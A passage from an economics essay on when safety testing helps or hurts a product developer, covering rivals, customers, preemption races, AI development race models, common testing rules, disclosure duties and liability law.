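The example closest to a product launch is in the online supplement, where Pavan and Tirole consider a firm deciding whether to enter a market. The firm can first investigate the cost of entry, ω. It earns a profit of π^m if it has the market to itself and π^d if a rival follows. If the rival stays out with probability *r*, the firm enters when it expects a cost below

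*r*π^m + (1 − *r*)π^d.

The rival's cost is ω plus an independent amount ε, which the first firm doesn't know. A firm that has investigated enters only when the cost looks low, so the rival can infer from that entry that its own cost is probably low too.

Suppose ω is uniform between 0 and 1, ε is uniform between −1 and 1, and π^d is 0.4. The table compares a firm known to have learned nothing with one known to have learned ω exactly, at no cost.

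| Monopoly profit π^m | Rival follows an uninformed firm | Rival follows an informed firm | Payoff if uninformed | Payoff if informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 56% | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 1.2 | 45% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.32 |

In both rows, the rival follows an informed firm more often than an uninformed one. When the monopoly profit is 0.8, the firm gains more from avoiding expensive markets than it loses to the rival. When the profit is 1.2, the firm has more to lose from competition and its own cost matters less, so free information makes it slightly worse off. The loss is far smaller than in the release game because the rival's response is gradual. The information makes the rival only 5 percentage points more likely to follow here, compared with a jump from 0 to 100% in the release game.

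Tirole (2015), in *Cognitive Games and Cognitive Traps*, shows that expectations about information can't create this kind of self-fulfilling trap in a two-player zero-sum game. This result doesn't apply to the release game, which is not zero-sum, because when a rival copies a bad product, the rival loses 10 and the developer loses 6.

### The best test is an imperfect one

A developer whose test is known to others may prefer one that misses some faults. Suppose half of products are good before testing, and the test is free, never fails a good product, and catches a faulty one with probability *d*. If the developer releases everything that passes, a released product is good with probability 1/(2 − *d*), or 5/6 when *d* is 0.8.

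Below that point, the rival stays out, and the developer's payoff is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × (1 − *d*) × 2 = 4 + *d*.

From 0.8 upwards, the rival follows, and the payoff is

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × (1 − *d*) × 8 = 4*d* − 2.

As the detection rate rises, the developer's payoff rises from 4 to almost 4.8, drops to 1.2, and rises again to 2 with a perfect test. The developer does best with a test that misses slightly more than a fifth of bad products, because it prevents most of the bad releases without convincing the rival. It could get the same result by running a perfect test on just under 80% of its products, chosen at random, if the rival couldn't tell which ones.

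False alarms can also protect the developer by making a rival less confident that a released product is good. With the test from earlier sections, which has a detection rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the rival is 82% sure that a released product is good. This is slightly too low for the rival to follow, and the developer's payoff is 4.3. Eliminating the false alarms would raise the rival's belief to about 83%, enough for it to follow, and cut the developer's payoff to 1.2. Blackwell's theorem, under which a less noisy version of a test is never worse, doesn't apply because the rival responds to the improvement.

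A weak test helps the developer only if the rival can verify that it is weak. Suppose the rival expects a detection rate of 0.79 and stays out. The developer could then secretly switch to a perfect test and raise its payoff from 4.79 to 5. If perfect tests are free and the rival can't see which test the developer uses, the rival will expect the perfect one, and the developer's payoff will be 2.

### Proving that no test took place

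A developer in the trap would like to prove that it has not tested, but it can usually prove only that it has, for example by showing a contract with a testing company. Pavan and Tirole find that such proof helps little, because it confirms the belief that makes the follower unfriendly. A developer gains more from evidence of how little it could have learned, such as proof that it couldn't have run more than a certain number of tests.

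A developer would do better still by committing in advance to reveal exactly how much testing it does. In the release game, a developer that made this commitment would choose not to test, even if the test were free, and would get a payoff of 4. But the commitment has to cover every test, because a rival that suspects an undisclosed test has no reason to stay out.

The developer might instead make testing visibly difficult for itself. If a test costs it 0.5, its payoff is 1.5. If it closed its test laboratory and could then get a test only from an outside company for more than 2, it would have no reason to test even if the rival expected it to, so it could release untested and get 4. Pavan and Tirole call this posing as an "informational puppy dog". A leader doing this hides its ability if it is good at finding things out, or makes sure everyone knows if it is too busy to investigate.

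This strategy can fail if the rival still takes a release as proof of a secret test. At a test cost of 2.5, the release game has a second equilibrium, in which the developer neither tests nor releases. The rival would follow any release, so an untested release would lose 2 on average and a tested one would not recover the cost of the test. Because the developer never releases, the rival never finds out whether its suspicion is correct.

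The suspicion is plausible. Testing and then releasing only good products would be worthwhile as long as the rival's chance of following was below 5/6, while releasing untested would be worthwhile only if that chance was below 2/3. A developer that has tested is therefore more likely to risk a surprise launch than one that hasn't. If the test cost more than 3, this would no longer be true, and the rival's belief would be hard to defend.

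Pavan and Tirole find a similar breakdown in Akerlof's market. The owner learns nothing about the asset's value and doesn't offer it for sale, even though both sides know that the buyer values it more. This happens because the buyer would take any offer as a sign that the owner had secretly discovered that the value was low.

A government could weaken the incentive to test by paying developers for each release, because developers that test their products release fewer of them. With a payment of 1 point per release, the equilibrium without testing would exist at any test cost above 0.5 instead of 1. Pavan and Tirole conclude that sellers' ability to acquire information can justify larger subsidies for trade. But in the market they study, every sale increases the combined payoff of buyer and seller. When products may be unsafe, testing prevents some releases that would leave society worse off.

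### Rivals with other sources of information

So far, the rival could learn about the product only from the developer's behaviour. In practice, it might also buy the released product and test it. Suppose it can run a perfect test for 0.5 before deciding whether to follow.

After an untested release, the rival now tests the product and follows if it is good, which is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the rival. The developer faces competition for every good product and bears the loss from every bad one, so its payoff falls from 4 to 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. With a free known test, it still gets 2. Testing raises the developer's payoff by 1 when the rival can easily test the product itself, because the rival no longer stays out for lack of information.

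The expectation trap still exists, but it is milder. At a cost of 1.5, the developer gets 0.5 if the rival expects a test and 1 if it doesn't. A developer whose products are easy for others to examine therefore stands to lose much less from testing than one whose rivals can only observe its releases.

Pavan and Tirole leave open what happens in general when both sides acquire information, but Tirole analyses one such case, a coordination game in which each player wants its action to match both an unknown fact and the other player's action. For example, two companies might be choosing a safety margin for the same technology. The right margin is either 1 above or 1 below the usual one, with equal probability. Each company loses the square of its distance from the right margin plus the square of its distance from the other company's margin. If neither investigates, both keep the usual margin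 and each loses 1. If both investigate, each loses only the cost of investigating.

When investigating costs between 0.5 and 2, it is an equilibrium for both companies to investigate and also for neither to. At a cost of 1.5, each company would prefer that neither investigated. But if one expects the other to investigate and adjust its margin, it will investigate too, because it would lose 2 by staying ignorant. At a cost of 0.75, the companies would be better off if both investigated, but they could be stuck in the equilibrium where neither does.

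#### When the products differ

A release is also less useful to a rival if safety depends on details that the two products don't share. Let *s* be the probability that the rival's product has the same quality as the developer's, and let the two products' qualities be unrelated otherwise. Even if the rival is certain that the developer's product is good, the rival's own product is good with probability (1 + *s*)/2, which is below 5/6 whenever *s* is below 2/3.

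In that case the rival never follows, and a free known test raises the developer's payoff from 4 to 5. If *s* is 0.8, the rival can still learn enough to follow, but the detection rate at which it starts to do so rises from 0.80 to about 0.91. The developer can therefore use a better test than before without the rival following. In the entry example, ε has a similar effect because it makes the rival's cost depend partly on something other than ω.

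Testing is therefore riskiest when the result concerns something general, such as whether a new type of product can be safe at all. A rival learns much less from a test that finds a faulty component specific to the developer's design.

### When a release reassures

Customers usually want the product to be good, so a release by a developer that tests is good news to them. In a version of the example with customers in place of the rival, customers respond well if they are at least 5/6 sure that the product is good. When they do, the developer earns 10 from releasing a good product and −2 from releasing a bad one. If customers are less sure, it earns 4 from a good product and −8 from a bad one.

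If customers know that a developer hasn't tested its product, the developer now does best to release nothing, because customers would be wary and a release would lose 2 on average. With a perfect test that costs 2 and that customers can see, the developer releases only good products, customers trust them, and its payoff is 5 − 2 = 3.

If the same test is hidden, the developer's payoff is at most 2. Customers can't trust every release, because the developer would then skip the test and get 4 instead of 3. In the best equilibrium, the developer tests 80% of the time and otherwise releases untested. A released product then has a 5/6 chance of being good, and two-thirds of customers trust it. Testing and releasing untested each give the developer a payoff of 2. There is also an equilibrium in which customers are wary of every release and the developer releases nothing.

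The developer would therefore give up at least 1 point to let customers see that it had tested. If the test itself required giving up less than 1 point, the developer would gain nothing by making the test visible, because customers would already know that testing was in the developer's interest.

Pavan and Tirole call these cases "anti-lemons". One example is an entrepreneur who starts a business and may later have to sell it. Investors take the decision to start it as a good sign, and pay more if they think the entrepreneur looked into its prospects first. Leaders in such games benefit from showing that they are well informed, the opposite of the "puppy dog" strategy of appearing uninformed.

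The expectation trap also disappears. If customers expect testing, a hidden test is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to the developer, because the developer could exploit their trust by releasing without testing. If they expect no testing, the test is worth 2 − 0 = 2. The developer therefore has less incentive to test when others expect it to, and may test too little to keep their trust.

The effect of accuracy is reversed too. The table shows the payoff from a free known test without false alarms.

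| Detection rate | Payoff when a rival is watching | Payoff when customers are watching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 0.79 | 4.79 | 1.16 |
| 0.80 | 1.20 | 4.80 |
| 0.90 | 1.60 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |

With customers watching, greater accuracy never hurts, and the improvement that brings them to 5/6 is worth more than all the others combined.

### Rivals and customers at the same time

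Rivals and customers both see most releases. Suppose that a rival that follows still lowers the developer's payoff by 6 points, and that wary customers lower the payoff from any release by a further *K* points. Both groups change their behaviour when they are 5/6 sure that the product is good.

| Cost of customers' wariness (*K*) | Payoff if known to be untested | Payoff with a free known test |
|---|---|---|
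| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |

Testing raises the developer's expected payoff if *K* is more than 2, even though the rival can take away 6. Without testing, the developer would face wary customers on every release, whereas with testing it faces the rival only when the product is good. The range of test costs that creates the expectation trap also narrows as *K* grows. It runs from 1.5 to 2 when *K* is 1, and disappears when *K* is 2.

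Customers and the rival may require different degrees of certainty. If a 2/3 belief that the product was safe were enough for customers, a test with a detection rate between 0.5 and 0.8 would satisfy them without attracting the rival, and the developer's payoff could reach almost 4.8. If customers trusted even an untested product, the developer could release it without testing and face no competitor, so a perfect test would lower its payoff from 4 to 2.

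#### Saying the same thing to both

A developer might try to influence rivals and customers by simply telling each whether its product is good. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, study when such unverifiable claims are credible. In the example below, the developer knows its product's quality, and each number is how much it gains if an audience believes the truth about that quality instead of the opposite.

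| | Customers | Rival | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product is good | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Product is bad | −3 | 5 | 2 |

If the developer spoke to each audience privately, it would tell customers that every product was good and tell the rival that every product was bad, so neither would believe it. When it makes one public statement to both, it gains 2 points by telling the truth, whether the product is good or bad, so both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

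A second audience can also prevent a speaker from communicating credibly with the first. For example, someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less honest if the candidate is going to read it. But a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest with both in public. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested this game in the laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the first.

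An action can also reveal information to two audiences at once. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, consider a firm whose choice of financing both investors and a competitor can see. The firm knows the level of demand but its competitor does not, as Wanzenried (2002) explains in *Signaling with Capital Structure Revisited*. If the firm's prospects are good, it wants investors to know, but the amount it borrows may reveal this to the competitor too.

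Gertner and colleagues show that the reasonable equilibria are those that maximise the firm's gross profit, averaged over what it might know about its prospects. If that average is 7 when the competitor can't tell good prospects from bad and 5 when it can, firms with good and bad prospects will choose the same financing. Often all the reasonable equilibria hide the difference in this way, whereas earlier models concentrated on equilibria in which stronger firms set themselves apart. When the difference is hidden, investors learn nothing from the choice either, and a firm with good prospects has to raise money on the same terms as one with bad prospects.

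## Testing when rivals may release first

Testing can also lower a developer's expected payoff by giving a rival time to release first. Suppose a safe product is worth 100 points to the developer that releases first and 40 to the one that releases second, and a rival has a 5% chance of releasing in any given week. The chance that the rival has not released after eight weeks is 0.95^8, or about 66%. If the developer spends those weeks testing, a safe product will be worth about 79.8 points on average, 20.2 fewer than if the developer were sure to release first.

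Whether the test is worth the delay depends on the losses it prevents. Suppose the developer has the usual test, a prior of 0.90 and a loss of 500 points from an unsafe release. As before, releasing untested is worth 40 points, and a test that took no time would raise this to 71. With an eight-week delay, the payoff is 0.81 × 79.8 − 0.02 × 500 = 54.6. The delay removes 16.4 of the 31 points the test would add, so the developer should still test.

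| Rival's chance of releasing each week | Value of a safe product after eight weeks | Payoff with an eight-week test | Longest test worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91.0 | 63.7 | 50 weeks |
| 5% | 79.8 | 54.6 | 19 weeks |
| 10% | 65.8 | 43.3 | 9 weeks |
| 20% | 50.1 | 30.6 | 4 weeks |

A fast rival may lead the developer to shorten the test before it gives up testing. Suppose a four-week version catches only 60% of unsafe products. If the rival has a 5% chance of releasing each week, the longer test still has the higher expected payoff, at 54.6 points compared with 52.0. If that chance is 10%, the shorter test has the higher expected payoff, at 44.3 points compared with 43.3.

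Delay hurts confident developers most. If a developer's prior is 0.99, the test result would hardly ever change its decision, so eight weeks of testing would lower its payoff from 94 points to about 74.

In this example, a developer has good reason to test once its rival has released, because waiting longer doesn't lower its payoff. With a prior of 0.90, it would lose 14 points on average by releasing untested, since coming second earns too little to cover the risk. If it tests first, its expected payoff is 22.4 points.

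### What a rival's silence means

So far, we have assumed that the developer learns nothing about its own product from when its rival releases. But if both products depend on the same unproven method, a rival that has not yet released may have found a fault in that method.

Suppose the method has a 50% chance of being good. If it is good, there is a 60% chance that the rival would have released by now. If it is bad, the rival would have found out and quietly given up. In 100 such cases, the rival is still silent in 20 of the 50 where the method is good and in all 50 where it is bad. So if the rival is silent, the probability that the method is good is 20/70, or about 29%.

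This inference depends on the rival hiding its failures. If it announced failures as quickly as it released successes, it would be silent in 20 of the good cases and 20 of the bad ones, so its silence would leave the probability at 0.5.

A rival's silence can make a test more valuable. A developer with a prior of 0.90 that the method is good would lower it to 0.78 after the same silence, and an untested release would lose 30 points on average. Without a test, the developer would now cancel, so a test that took no time would be worth 48.7 points instead of 31. The rival is also less of a threat than it seemed, because it has probably given up if the method is bad.

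The developer can't be sure of any of this. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) points out that a company unable to see its competitors' results may have fallen behind without knowing it, or may be about to finish first with a project that was bound to fail.

### Races in which failures stay private

In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) model firms all considering the same risky project. Only the first to invest can earn anything, and only if the project is good. While a firm waits, it runs a free test that may produce proof that the project is bad. If a firm finds such proof, it becomes public with a fixed probability, and otherwise the other firms never learn of it.

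For example, suppose the project is 50% likely to be good, costs 70 points and earns 100 if it succeeds. If the project is bad, each firm's test reveals this at a rate of 0.8 per year. Investing at once would lose 20 points on average. A firm with no rivals and a discount rate of 10% a year would test for about 3.8 years and expect a profit of 9.1 points. If two firms compete, neither can wait that long, because the other would invest just before it did.

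| Share of failures made public | Earliest investment by either of two firms | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.06 years | 0 |
| 20% | 0.92 years | 0 |
| 80% | 0.60 years | 0 |
| 100% | 0.53 years | 0 |

When failures are private, a firm that finds itself first has to wonder whether its rival dropped out after a bad result. Bobtcheff and colleagues call this a winner's curse, and firms respond by testing for longer. When failures are public, firms learn from each other and invest sooner. In both cases, they invest as soon as they expect to break even, so competition removes all they could have gained from testing. The chance that someone invests in a bad project is also about 21% in both cases.

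The profit is zero only because the firms are identical and the loser gets nothing. If one firm publishes every failure and the other publishes none, the secretive firm expects 8.6 points (ignoring discounting) because it learns from both tests, while the open firm learns only from its own and still expects zero. A developer in a close race therefore has a reason to keep failed tests to itself, even though publishing them would cost nothing directly. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when competition is severe, a policy that increases both firms' disclosure equally can lower their combined profit.

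However, an earlier version of the paper, *Negative results in science* (2022), notes that a social planner who mainly wants to avoid bad investments may prefer failures to stay private, because firms then wait for more evidence.

### How drug companies react to a rival's failure

Drug companies usually disclose when they abandon a project, so researchers can see how competitors respond. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 projects, each consisting of one drug for one disease, in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared how often companies dropped projects in the two quarters after news of a competitor's failure with how often they dropped similar projects without such recent news.

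| Competitor's failed project | Change in the rate of dropping one's own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

On average, drug companies dropped 1.2% of projects per quarter, so most projects continued even when that rate doubled. A competitor's failure reduces competition, but it may also mean that the drug's mechanism doesn't work. For projects with the same mechanism, that possibility clearly mattered more than the reduced competition. When the failed drug had a different mechanism and few competitors were developing drugs for the disease, companies were more likely to continue their own projects.

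Similar drugs might also fail around the same time for the same reason, without any company learning from another. Krieger found no significant rise in exits during the three quarters before a competitor's announcement, which makes this explanation less likely. Companies with drugs already in phase III trials did not respond to phase II failures, presumably because they had better evidence of their own.

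Krieger estimates that if companies hadn't learned from competitors' failures, they would have run another 1,683 project-quarters of phase II trials, and that this learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. The study suggests that a competitor's test can replace part of one's own, and that a developer whose failures are public pays for information that its rivals use for free. It doesn't show whether companies were right to drop the projects.

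### Learning who is ahead

In the best-known model of an AI race, published by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, developers may learn how capable they and their rivals are, but they learn nothing new about the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains the model clearly.

Each developer has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows the developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's product then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which gives everyone a payoff of 0. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 0.9, losing is 90% as bad as a disaster.

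If all developers know each other's capability, the winner's safety is its lead in capability divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety of 0.5, and one ahead by 0.09 chooses 0.1. The leader would like to be more careful, but its rival could then overtake it by taking more risk.

The table shows two developers with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities that are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2. The payoffs assume a prize of 100 points.

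| What developers know | Risk of disaster | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 55 |
| Only their own capability | 30% | 38 |
| Everyone's capability | 38% | 34 |

Here more knowledge leaves both developers worse off. A developer that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and two developers that know they are close in capability both cut safety. But learning the rival's capability as well as their own does not always increase the risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the risk is 65% when developers know only their own capability and 63% when they also know their rival's.

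Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, question the assumption that even the smallest lead always wins. In their model, a developer whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. Revealing capabilities then leads developers to compete harder and cut safety if they find they are close, but allows them to be more careful if they find they are far apart.

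In Emery and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only if *m* is above about 6. When *m* is 6, a developer with a typical lead of 0.48 would win about 95% of the time if both were equally careful. When *m* is lower, luck matters more, and publishing capabilities makes the race safer. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's product can cause a disaster too, partly because each developer then relies on the other's precautions.

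These results matter for safety testing because a test for dangerous capabilities also measures capability. If a developer publishes the result, its rivals learn how far it has got and how dangerous its product might be, but not how to build it. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that publish all their capability findings at once slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because no one can get ahead.

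### Learning that something is dangerous

A developer that discovers a danger might warn its rivals to slow them down, and *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines why they may not believe the warning. In the model, two laboratories each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Each laboratory knows that its rival would benefit if it slowed down, so it may suspect that a warning is a trick.

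Suppose a rival thinks a serious danger is 10% likely, and expects the developer to send a warning every time the danger is real and half the time when it isn't. A warning then raises the rival's estimate only to 18%. If the rival expected a warning only 5% of the time when the danger isn't real, its estimate would rise to 69%.

The model's main finding on credibility is that rivals must be nearly able to verify the evidence themselves. Sharing only the most alarming evidence can backfire, because rivals then trust shared evidence less. In the model, both laboratories can also fall into a trap where, for fear of losing their place in the race, they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, so even strong warnings fail to produce joint action. A developer that tests and finds a danger may therefore have to choose between delaying alone and taking the risk.

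Developers may not need a warning if they already agree about the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that know how large the risk of disaster is and can change their speed of development at any time. A disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study is for both firms to race at full speed. If it is high, the firms hold back without any agreement to do so, because a disaster would end their profits. If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

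### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

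The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, also did not predict their choices.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised by about 80% to 90% the odds that the participant would play unsafe next. Participants who were ahead tended to play more safely, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

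This fits the idea that developers cut safety in response to their rivals, but it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. The participants were also not running companies, and they could not learn anything by testing. Many took a risk that they had known about from the start.

### When everyone has to test

A developer that tests alone gives its rivals time to catch up. If every rival has to test for as long as it does, this disadvantage should disappear. In the opening example, the developer has finished its product and the rival hasn't. If the rival must also spend eight weeks testing after it finishes its product, the developer is sure to release first. The developer's payoff rises from 54.6 points to 71, the same as if the test took no time.

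A common testing rule can restore some of the expected payoff a developer loses when rivals release first. It restores less if some rivals are outside the rule or can finish the required tests faster.

| Testing rule | Payoff with an eight-week test |
|---|---|
| Only the developer tests | 54.6 |
| The rival's test takes four weeks | 62.0 |
| Rivals outside the rule have a 2% chance of releasing each week | 63.7 |
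| Every rival tests for eight weeks | 71.0 |

A common rule also can't protect a developer from the result of its own test. If the rule forbids releasing products that fail, a developer with a prior of 0.99 loses 5.9 points, as it did under the binding release rule in the earlier example. A developer that has to repair its product and repeat an eight-week test could still lose its lead, even if all its rivals follow the same rule.

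#### Standards and waiting periods

The form of the rule also matters. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares a minimum safety standard with a fixed waiting period. In its model, a product becomes better and safer the longer its developer works on it, but nobody learns anything from testing. The first developer to release gets a larger share of the market.

In Qi's main example, the first developer to release gets 70% of the market. A developer without rivals would release at time 2.40, but two competing developers both release at 0.38. If a perfect product were worth 100 points in total, each would get about 15 points, compared with 36 if both waited until 2.40. By Qi's formula, either could get 21 by releasing after the other, so the two would probably not release together. A standard that kept both from releasing before 2.64, the best date for society in the example,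 would also give each about 36 points, although a developer that followed it alone would be at a disadvantage.

Qi argues that a fixed waiting period would do harm if developers had to freeze their products during it, because they would submit earlier by the length of the wait and release worse products at the same time as before. But this doesn't follow from the payoffs in the model. If everyone has to wait equally long, all payoffs shrink in the same proportion, so nobody has a new reason to submit early.

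The argument would work if something, such as a competitor not covered by the rule, fixed the date by which a developer had to be on the market. The waiting period would then reduce the time for development. Qi accepts that a waiting period could improve products if developers were free to keep working on them during it.

Qi also notes two practical limits to a common standard. The European Union's AI Act applies only to products offered in the EU, so developers may release elsewhere first. And if regulators can't say precisely what the standard requires, it may delay releases more than it tests their safety.

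#### Rules that leave speed free

Even a rule that covers everyone may leave developers free to compete in other ways. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

Gan models three laboratories that divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three. In the main scenario, a racing laboratory should accept one more month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over time) by at least 0.083. Under a common limit on research, a reduction of 0.0025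 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the prize, because a delay that applies to everyone doesn't change anyone's chance of winning.

A rule about safety alone does not have this effect. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the laboratories also increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 53.6%, but the faster race offsets part of the benefit. The model probably exaggerates this response, because its laboratories lose no revenue when they divert computing power from customers. Gan also chose the strength of the competition to fit an assumed speed, so the figures illustrate the argument rather than measure real companies.

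How well a common rule works also depends on whether developers can see that others are following it. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a product, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will give up first.

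## Disclosure duties and liability for known risks

Even without rivals, the law can change what a test is worth to a developer. It may require the developer to publish the results, and courts may make the developer pay more for a danger it knew about than for one it didn't. The higher penalty for known dangers can leave the developer worse off for having tested, while a duty to publish makes a test less valuable but not necessarily harmful to the developer.

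### A duty to publish

In Matthews and Postlewaite's model, a duty to publish every result stopped sellers from testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) shows that testing can still be profitable under such a duty if the developer can adjust its price and sales to the result.

In the model, each developer is the only seller of its product and can pay to learn how much harm the product does to each buyer. Buyers bear that harm themselves, so they compare what the product is worth to them with its price plus the harm they expect.

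Suppose the developer sells 10 − *T* units, where *T* is the price plus the harm buyers expect, and production costs nothing. If buyers expect a harm of *h*, the most profitable price is (10 − *h*)/2. The developer then sells (10 − *h*)/2 units, for a profit of (10 − *h*)²/4. The harm is either 0 or 8, with equal probability.

| What everyone knows about the harm | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
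| It is 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| It is 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is equally likely to be 0 or 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If the developer tests and has to publish the result, its profit is 25 or 1, which averages 13. Without a test, its profit is 9, so the test is worth 4. In general, if π(*h*) is the profit at harm *h*, a test with mandatory publication is worth the average of π(*h*) minus π at the average harm.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that this value is positive by imagining a developer that tests but sells the same quantity whatever the result. In the example, a developer that always sold 3 units could charge 7 for the harmless product, but would have to pay each buyer 1 to take the harmful one. Its average profit would be 9, the same as without a test. It can raise that profit by selling more of the harmless product and less of the harmful one.

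The test would be worth 8 to society if the product sold at cost. Because demand is a straight line, the test is worth half that to the developer. A developer may therefore decline a test that would be worth running for society.

### Freedom to stay silent

Now suppose a test costs 6 for half of developers and 15 for the other half. Under a duty to publish, nobody would pay 6 or more for a test worth 4, so every developer would earn 9.

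If publication is voluntary, the developers with the cheaper test will use it, publish the result if the harm is 0 and hide it if the harm is 8. Three-quarters of all developers then publish nothing, and a third of those are hiding a bad result. Buyers can't tell which ones, so they expect a harm of 5.33 from every silent developer's product.

| | Duty to publish | Voluntary publication |
|---|---|---|
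| Expected profit with a test | 13 | 15.2 |
| Expected profit without a test | 9 | 5.4 |
| Value of the test | 4 | 9.8 |

When publication is voluntary, the developer can hide a bad result, which raises the expected profit from testing by 2.2. Voluntary publication also makes buyers distrust untested products, which lowers the profit from not testing by 3.6. Polinsky and Shavell show that both effects are general, so a test is always worth more to a developer that is allowed to withhold the result.

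Developers do not necessarily gain from this freedom. After any testing costs, those with the cheaper test earn 9.2 and the others earn 5.4, an average of 7.3. In this example, a duty to publish would stop all testing but raise the average to 9. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better for society. When publication is voluntary, more good results reach buyers, but buyers misjudge the products of developers who stay silent.

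A duty to publish works only if the authorities can find out whether a developer has a result. Polinsky and Shavell assume this is possible because the state can compel testimony under oath and demand documents.

### Paying for harm regardless of knowledge

Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers know they will get full compensation, so they don't care how dangerous the product is. The developer therefore has nothing to gain by hiding a test result, so a duty to publish makes no difference.

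The test is still worth 4. The developer now has to pay compensation for the harm, so it charges 5 for the harmless product, sells 5 units and again makes a profit of 25. For the harmful product it charges 9, sells 1 unit and again makes a profit of 1. Without a test it would charge 7, sell 3 units and pay an average of 4 in compensation on each, for a profit of 9.

This equivalence no longer holds if buyers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals. The developer would then want to publish even a bad result, because careful buyers suffer less harm and the developer pays less compensation. Polinsky and Shavell add that the law would have to deny compensation to careless buyers, who would otherwise have no reason to take precautions.

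Under a *negligence* rule, a developer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model, every developer takes the required care and never pays, so voluntary publication again makes a test more valuable. But the model fixes the required care before anyone tests, whereas in practice a court may expect more of a developer that knew about a danger.

### When courts penalise knowledge

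Suppose a product brings in revenue of 50 and has a fault with probability 0.1. A developer that releases a faulty product pays 30 in damages if it didn't know about the fault and 120 if it did. Without a test, the developer releases the product and expects a payoff of 50 − 0.1 × 30 = 47.

If the developer runs a free and perfectly accurate test, it will cancel a bad product, because knowingly releasing one would lose 70. It then earns 50 with probability 0.9, for an expected payoff of 45. This is 2 less than without the test, even though nobody outside the company reacts to the test before the release.

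Without the penalty for knowledge, the developer would release a bad product even after finding the fault, because 50 in revenue exceeds 30 in damages. The test would then leave the developer's expected payoff unchanged. The penalty takes away the profitable option of releasing a product known to be bad, much as a binding release rule would.

The result depends on how the law treats a developer that did not test.

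| Damages if the developer didn't know | Damages if it knew | Payoff without a test | Payoff with a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| 30 | 120 | 47 | 45 | −2 |
| 30 | 30 | 47 | 47 | 0 |
| 120 | 120 | 38 | 45 | 7 |

In the last row, courts impose damages of 120 on any developer that *should have known* about the fault. Ignorance no longer reduces the damages, so testing is worth 7. In general, a perfect test lowers the payoff if the damages for an unknown fault are less than both the revenue and the damages for a known fault.

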